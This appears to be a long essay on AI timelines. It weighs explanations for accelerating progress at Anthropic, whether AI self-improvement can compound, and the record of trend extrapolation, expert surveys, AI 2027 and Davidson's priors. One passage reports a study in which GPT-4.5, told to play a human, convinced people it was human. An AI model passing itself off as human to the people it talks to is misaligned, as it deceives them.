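One explanation is a one-time jump in scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that it also fits a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A larger model raises scores once, and the gain comes more from its size than from AI helping its makers. Anthropic's own fit gives this some support, because it placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the previous trend but the smaller Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above it. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope, as dprkay accepts. A slope 1.63 times the old one would still be a substantial acceleration, and it is within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

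Another explanation for the speed-up in late 2025 is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models trained by large-scale RL were introduced. This was mostly due to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when they began improving about twice as fast and caught up with OpenAI's. Each company sped up once, and the frontier did not speed up a second time. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 break, because the agents of the time were too weak, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later break needs a different cause.

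METR's public findings only partly settle whether the acceleration came from a late RL speed-up or from AI's help with research. METR said that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, which is close to a concession. But it also thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, so the balance of causes must have shifted during the year. The evidence for that shift is probably among the material Anthropic removed. The two explanations have opposite implications for the future, because a late RL speed-up is a one-time gain of the kind Ord describes, while help from AI can grow as the AI improves.

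The third explanation is spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, describes sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some criticised the study's lack of empirical rigour, and others observed that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on compute, which was growing even faster than capability.

Comparing the two growth rates doesn't settle much. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly equal improvement, so inputs always grow much faster than scores, whether or not AI helps. Spending could explain an acceleration only if it started growing faster around October 2025. METR ruled this out for training compute, but the budget also covers experiments, specially written training data and the computation that Anthropic's own AI agents use. The spending on agents makes it hard to separate AI from money as an explanation. If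 Anthropic gets its speed by running its models on an enormous scale for its own staff, then AI caused the acceleration, but the speed-up could continue only as long as the company could fund it.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Even if AI caused most of the doubling, the pace could stay doubled without rising further. Cotra's "naive" extrapolation to superintelligence requires the speedup to compound. In a simplified case, a year's worth of old progress takes six months at the doubled pace. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 12 months. If each takes 90% as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 60 months. If each takes six months, progress continues at twice the old pace without accelerating.

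The first two cases have the same defect as the revenue table, because they imply unlimited progress by a fixed date, which is impossible. Progress must reach some limit, but people disagree about whether that limit is just above today's models or far beyond human ability. METR, whose analysis Anthropic redacted, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and that it was not confident in its current view.

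Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the loop of AI self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain in AI now produces a further gain 10% to 20% as large. The further gains then total 11% to 25% of the original one, and the process fades out. Naam still expects incredibly rapid progress, and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

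The doubling in METR's report doesn't refute Naam's estimate. The pace could double once as AI tools go from nearly useless to very useful, then rise little further if each later improvement in the tools matters less. But Naam wrote before METR's report, and his estimate depends on how quickly returns to research diminish, which the redacted evidence would help to show. If the company-wide pace doubled a third or fourth time, his estimate would be hard to defend.

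### What each side expects for 2027

The disagreements are mainly about which of three paces will hold. The table extrapolates METR's 50% horizon from 40 hours in September 2026 and gives the yearly rise on Anthropic's index, where dprkay puts the current trend at 29 points a year. The first row shows a return to the older pace on each measure, and the last shows what happens if both paces double again at once.

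| Pace | Rise on Anthropic's index in a year | METR horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old pace | about 15 points | 180 hours |
| Continues | 29 points | 720 hours |
| Doubles again | 58 points | 12,900 hours |

Ord's argument leads to something like the first row, as does the budget argument in *METR Time Horizons*. nostalgebraist's reading fits the second row, since OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own break. Even in the second row, the horizon would be 18 working weeks, so people who expect no explosion are still predicting a year of substantial progress on METR's tasks. Naam denies that such horizons carry over to real work, where agents inside OpenAI improved far more slowly at 80% success. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about capability, but they expect slow-moving economic forces to limit growth to about 4–5% a year.

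People who think progress will compound expect the big change within the year. thezvi relays Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. METR gives no date but sees a significant risk that further progress will accelerate the pace again.

The first two rows differ by a factor of four, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13, so one model's result may not be enough to tell them apart. Results from a year of models from several companies probably would be enough. If the third row were right, that would be obvious long before December, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure it.

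## How well past forecasts have done

People were extending trend lines long before there were any for AI. Continuing METR's line uses the same method that others have applied to the cost of transistors, solar panels and beer, and researchers have checked how accurate such forecasts have been.

### Fifty-three falling costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from memory chips and DNA sequencing to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each possible starting year, they used only the six years of data up to that point to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

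Their model uses $y$, the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year $y$ changes by a constant amount $\mu$, the trend, plus a random shock $n$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by about 10%. A line fitted through all the points would instead treat the increase as temporary.

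Suppose a forecaster has seen $m$ yearly changes and wants to know the cost $\tau$ years from now. Let $K$ be the typical size of a shock. The shocks still to come add $K^2\tau$ to the expected squared error. The forecaster must also estimate the trend by averaging the $m$ past changes, and that average has a squared error of $K^2/m$. A mistake in the slope grows with distance, so after $\tau$ years it adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together these give

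$$\text{expected squared error} \approx K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

With seven yearly changes, the bracket is $2 + 4/7 = 2.57$ for a forecast two years ahead and $5 + 25/7 = 8.57$ for one five years ahead. The squared error is therefore 3.3 times as large at five years, and the error itself 1.8 times. Beyond seven years, the mistake in the slope contributes more than the new shocks do. (The full formula has another factor, $(m-1)/(m-3)$, because the forecaster has to estimate $K$ too. It is 1.5 here at any distance.)

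Solar panels show what this means in money. Their price fell by about 10% a year, with a typical shock of about 15%. For a forecaster who has seen seven yearly changes and starts from a price of $1 a watt, the formula gives:

| | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast price | $0.82 | $0.61 |
| Typical range | $0.64 to $1.04 | $0.39 to $0.94 |

About a third of outcomes would fall outside these ranges. The two-year forecast is more precise, but the five-year forecast is a better guide to whether the price will fall at all, because the trend grows faster than the random variation.

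In the actual data, errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond found that a shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction, and the model fitted well once they allowed for this. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, up to the sixteen years they tested. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

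The test makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by roughly 13% a year. Farmer and Lafond also point out that a kilowatt-hour is always the same product, while televisions have changed enormously. AI is more like televisions, since METR has had to replace or revise its tasks to keep measuring it.

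Still, the formula gives a rough estimate of the error in a date taken from METR's chart, which covers about seven years. Among the 53 technologies, faster progress came with bigger shocks, typically about three quarters the size of the yearly trend. If time horizons behave the same way, a two-year forecast would typically be off by about 1.2 years of progress and a five-year forecast by about 2.3 years. Allowing for shocks that come in runs raises these errors to about 1.5 and 2.9 years. These estimates extend the pattern beyond the data, because even at its original pace the time horizon grew faster than the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and that was the fastest fall among the 53.

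### Trends against experts

The usual alternative is to ask experts in the technology. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts have found many of them inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with the true value too often falling outside the experts' range. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

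Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took six energy technologies for which experts had given past cost estimates, made trend forecasts from various past years, and checked both against the costs observed in 2019. Some of the models extended past cost trends over time. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Overall, the models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs more often.

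However, every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. A trend line includes the effects of past policies but not of later changes. AI forecasts could be too low or too high for the same reason, since help from AI could speed up research and a shortage of money could slow it down.

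Using several trend methods protects against forecast errors less than it seems to. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when a forecast based on time was too high or too low, the forecast from Wright's law was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Two methods that rely on the same historical data may agree only because they make the same mistake.

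Trend methods also need data that new technologies lack. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customized, which they can judge reliably. The rate of cost decline is then taken from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. AI forecasters may likewise learn more by asking experts which tasks are hard to check or practise than by asking them when highly capable AI will arrive.

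### Two forecasts that were too bold

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had some reason for optimism, because programs he and Allen Newell had written could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles. But the twenty years were his judgment, because nobody had a measured trend that could be extended to "any work". In 1958 Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years later.

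In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast was closer to a measured trend than Simon's. The best programs' error rate on the ImageNet photographs had fallen from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. But that trend covered only labelling photographs, and he relied on judgment to extend it to medical scans and then to a radiologist's whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans a patient needs. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire them. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

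These forecasts are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often bold forecasts fail. They are still useful examples of how a forecast can go wrong when the forecaster has no measurements of what they are forecasting.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at an argument he had found reasonably compelling, that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. On that argument, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but by much less than the argument suggested.

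Greenblatt then erred in the other direction. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That autumn, METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about two in total, mostly because of AI.

### The forecasters who gave 2.3%

The 2022 tournament that produced the extinction estimates also asked short-term questions, and some now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of 172. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the field had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) had given it 2.3%. Both groups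 also underestimated language models' performance on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

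Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than four independent misses would be, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who got that wrong would probably have got all four wrong. But the superforecasters were further off than the experts every time, which suggests that general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about the field.

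The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Their forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air were too high by factors of about 30 and 60. So the participants were not simply cautious about technology. Hydrogen costs are hard to forecast even with trend models. *The structure of technological learning* shows that cost projections for hydrogen equipment can differ substantially, even at the same learning rate, depending on how much manufacturers in different regions are assumed to learn from one another.

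The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

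This result is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it sounds. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and the simple rules do well on both. The result also combines all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that the trend rule would have predicted the Olympiad medal, for which there was no long series to extend.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts to make regular forecasts about AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

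Extending a trend line can also produce forecasts that are too low. METR's first study, from March 2025, put the best model's time horizon at about one hour and the doubling time at seven months. Continuing that trend to September 2026 gives about six hours, but GPT-6 Astra reached about 40. At the old pace, reaching 40 hours would have taken about nineteen months longer. That error is somewhat larger than the typical error Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for an eighteen-month forecast, but well within the range of ordinary misses.

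### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI agents take over coding and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had written a similar essay in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, says that a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 essay for a slightly garbled history of those years.

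The scenario's title misled some people about the forecast. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the takeoff, but his median was later. The two can differ because a takeoff could come decades after 2027 but not much before it. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile. So if no takeoff happens in 2027, that would count against the scenario, but only mildly against what its authors believed.

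The AI Futures Project later checked the many numbers in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |

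Overall, the authors estimate that real progress has run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the takeoff spans 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on how much weight each measure gets. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally gives 75%. For coding time horizons at 80% success, progress was 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the forecast's model, but 66% of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

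A critic quoted in a comment thread at Second Thoughts thought the average hid the most important failure. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, and the rest of the scenario depends on this speed-up. A defender replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it is indirect evidence about how much AI speeds up research.

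Other people's forecasts for 2025 had similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents, according to the AI Futures Project, expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to roughly 70–90% of the pace it had predicted. Part of the increase may be because it stopped grading its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and for compute in late 2025. It also reported that two of its predictions had not come true: the public was less concerned about AI than expected, and China's government had not, as far as the project knew, merged its AI projects into one national effort.

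The forecasters graded their own forecast, which gives them an interest in the result, though they also published their misses. A larger problem is that a forecast's accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to real work. Naam calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases, but finds that the AI 2027 scenario overestimates how long a task agents can complete inside OpenAI. Kokotajlo himself has called AI 2027 more speculative than his 2021 essay, because only its first two years or so continue ordinary trends.

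### Dates that move

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had moved its dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027.

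Some of the April change came from measurements. METR's new tasks and models showed a faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Growing from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months a doubling, this judgment alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

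Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Let $u$ be the speed-up now and $u^*$ the speed-up an automated coder would give. If the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \cdot \log_2\frac{u^* - 1}{u - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses of $u = 2$, $u^* = 20$ and $d = 5$ give a wait of $5 \times \log_2 19$, or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The result is sensitive to today's speed-up, $u$, which nobody has measured well. METR's most recent trial found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because of selection effects. The wait would be about 33 months with a speed-up of 1.2 and about 44 months with 1.04.

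Kokotajlo got similar dates from this method, one based on time horizons and one based on revenue, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. It is a rather weak reason for confidence, since he chose the inputs for all three, and methods that rely on overlapping evidence tend to be wrong together. The group admitted that a wish to confirm existing views might have influenced the choice of inputs.

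The three forecasters also disagreed a great deal. Each gave a median and a range that they expected to contain the true date 80% of the time:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Median for an automated coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

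Less than three months later, they all changed their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted the report as showing that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. thezvi reports that Lifland's median for this had been around 2030.

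By the authors' estimate, the speed-up from AI had gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. Progress may really have jumped, but the estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as a factor of 1.3. If that were the true figure and 80% of the extra speed came from AI, the AI-driven acceleration would be a factor of 1.24, which is within what Greenblatt had expected for the year.

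Since August, the group's forecast has also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that companies go as fast as they technically can. A government pause that delayed AI until 2035 would therefore not make the forecast wrong. This assumption is reasonable in a forecast for people deciding whether to impose a pause, but it makes the forecast harder to score.

thezvi thinks much of the November shift was overdue, because the companies had already been saying what METR confirmed. This would be a fault in the earlier forecasts. Someone who makes full use of the available evidence should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026, which is too short a run to tell slow reactions from bad luck.

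Forecasts from large surveys have also moved in both directions. The dates of 2061 and 2138 mentioned earlier come from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which its organizers repeated in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the latest results, from 2,778 researchers.

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | All occupations fully automatable |
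|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between the first two surveys, to 2164. A year later, the third survey moved it 48 years earlier, to 2116. ChatGPT appeared between the second and third surveys, but one year's news can hardly justify so large a change in such a distant forecast. More likely, people have no firm basis for choosing between the two dates. The researchers did better on at least one nearer milestone, though they were too cautious. In 2016 they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022.

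On Metaculus, where anyone can make and revise forecasts, the forecast date for general AI moved from around fifty years away in 2020 to about 2031 at the end of 2024. By July 2026 it had moved more than a year later, to October 2032, while METR's trend got steeper. Forecasters may have been thinking about the question's other requirements, which include physical skills.

### Where extrapolation has won

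Extrapolation has worked most clearly for quantities measured for years in the same units, such as the cost of a kilowatt-hour. It has forecast these better than individual experts over several years, and Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead, though the range of likely outcomes was wide by then. The nearest equivalents in AI are spending and the price of compute.

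Forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons can be checked against only a few years of results. Over one to three years, people who relied on judgment usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, though SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was an exception. METR's trend line for time horizons was also too low, but the horizon did keep doubling, as the trend implied. The trend is therefore a better starting point than an expert's judgment for forecasting test performance in 2028, with an allowance for an error of a year or more.

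Human judgment has done well mainly on questions that are settled within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus contest for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. But these contests cover short-term events, and in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

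No method has such a record for the date when machines will do most human work. A trend forecaster must decide what time horizon or index score would be enough for that, and Kokotajlo's change from three years to one shows how much can depend on the decision. Simon relied on judgment for his whole forecast, and Hinton for the last part of his. Extrapolation can replace some of this with measurement, but nobody has yet tested it on the part that still requires judgment.

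## How much evidence is enough, and what would count

Every forecast of highly capable AI includes some judgment that nobody has tested, so readers have to decide how much support to ask for before they believe one. Many people would apply the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in 1980. The rule has an exact form in probability theory:

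$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is false})}$$

A claim with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. Making it as likely as not takes evidence that is 999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. For a claim that starts at 20%, the evidence needs to be only four times as probable. The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is therefore correct, but it can't be used to work out how extraordinary a given claim is.

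Starting odds matter less when others can check the evidence thoroughly. In autumn 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the claim was still unverified when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded by announcing that "superintelligence is arriving". Most claimed proofs of famous problems fail, but mathematicians can check this one line by line, and a correct proof would overcome any initial doubt. Nobody can check Wang's claim that way, so how much readers believe it depends much more on what they already thought.

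### Is the claim extraordinary?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that such forecasts had at first seemed too wild to him. He thought this reaction usually means that some simple way of looking at a claim makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that a startup will be the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups, and hardly any turn out like Google. Karnofsky looked for similar arguments against transformative AI and asked how strong each one was.

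Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. One objection is that humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, so if the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history combined, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a century. Before counting the reasons to think this century is special, he still found a gap of about a hundredfold between his estimate and the chance he would give an ordinary century. But that burden of proof applies to a much larger claim than the one about capability, because someone can expect machines to do most desk work by 2060 without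 believing that no other century will matter as much.

A stronger argument is that if AI were about to cause explosive economic growth, growth should already be speeding up. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, and AI that automated science might make it grow by 100% a year. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. His main answer was that growth has sped up over most of economic history, and that a model fitted to the whole record projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned against putting much weight on the projection, because the model can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. His answer shows that growth needn't stay steady, but it gives little reason to expect a change soon.

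Others object that technologists have always said human-level AI was close. According to a history by Open Philanthropy's own staff, excessive optimism about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. So the record up to 2021 contains one clear wave of failed forecasts, including Herbert Simon's, and one wave is a much weaker reason for doubt than a long series would be. Karnofsky pointed out that three of the analyses he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run.

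He also distrusted any rule that would reject every wild claim, because people who did live in the most important century would use it to conclude they didn't. That is true, but a rule that accepted every such claim would mislead people in all the other centuries. Whichever rule people start with, they need evidence about the particular case.

### A starting probability from a short history

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to calculate a starting probability for AGI using almost no evidence about AI itself. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

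The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked on a similar problem, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After $n$ years without AGI, it gives a $1/(n+2)$ chance of AGI in the next year. But it implies that the people at Dartmouth should have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never go that fast.

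Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a chance $p$ that suits such projects. After $n$ years without success, the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/p}.$$

With his central value of $p = 1/300$, the chance of AGI in the first year is 0.33%. By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed without AGI, on his definition, and the chance for 2027 is $1/(70 + 300)$, or 0.27%, which is only about a fifth lower. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $p$. Davidson thought it would be hard to justify anything above 1/50 or below 1/3000.

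| Chance in the first year ($p$) | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The ten-year chance varies by a factor of about 24 across the range of $p$ that Davidson found defensible, so the choice of $p$ largely determines the answer. He chose it by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievement. One comparison used 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Under his formula, a project has an even chance of success within 75 years if $p$ is 1/76. But the list leaves out abandoned projects, and his other comparisons gave lower values. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and called all of his arguments for it fairly weak.

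The formula also assumes a particular rate at which people revise their first guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of someone who starts with a 1/100 chance of success and then sees 100 failures. Under Davidson's usual setting, the chance falls to 1/200, but if the person holds the first guess ten times as firmly, it falls only to 1/110.

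Davidson also measured effort by researchers' working time and by the compute behind the largest AI systems, instead of by calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so the next decade's effort would be large compared with all the effort so far. In 2021, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' time and 15% using compute. Weighing all three, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He concluded that a figure much below 5% for 2036 has to come from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than from the failures so far.

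A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach "useless", because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and gives no information about later ones. Davidson had already replied to a similar worry, arguing that trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of possible durations, and that other descriptions give similar results if they start from similar assumptions. This answers the complaint about trials, but not the objection that nobody knows $p$, the chance that a trial succeeds.

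Davidson's method deliberately ignores how capable AI already is. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 most of the debate was about the evidence his method leaves out, so his figures are only a starting point.

Davidson's estimates show that a forecast of AGI within several decades needs moderately strong evidence, while a forecast for next year needs very strong evidence. Karnofsky's estimates for transformative AI, a slightly different target, were 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. To get from Davidson's 13% to 50%, a reader needs evidence about seven times as probable if AI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. To get from 20% to two in three, the factor is eight. A good series of measurements could plausibly supply that. Anyone who wants to show that AGI will probably arrive in 2027 has to start from 0.27%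 and needs a factor of about 370, or perhaps 100 with the measures of effort that raise Davidson's estimate.

### Etzioni's warning signs

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, proposed judging the question by watching for specific signs, which he called canaries. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said he had tired of the "speculative back and forth" between people who expected superintelligence soon and people who didn't. If one of the signs appeared, he said, AI was much closer than he and others had thought. If none did, superintelligence was still hypothetical, and perhaps decades or centuries away. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the four signs from his article in MIT Technology Review: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions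 of the Turing test. In October 2020 he said none had appeared.

AI has met the language sign most clearly. When Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what he should do, Alexa didn't know. He said that a substantive conversation on a rich topic would count as a sign, and by 2026 people had such conversations with chatbots every day. He also told Stanford HAI that he would begin a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a machine, then pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a human character. That result might not impress Etzioni, who agreed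 that such contests test human gullibility.

Etzioni said the driving sign would be met only when machines drove as well as people, and so far it has been partly met. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities without a driver, and its own published comparisons show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But its cars work only in areas the company has prepared for them, whereas a person can rent a car in an unfamiliar country and drive away.

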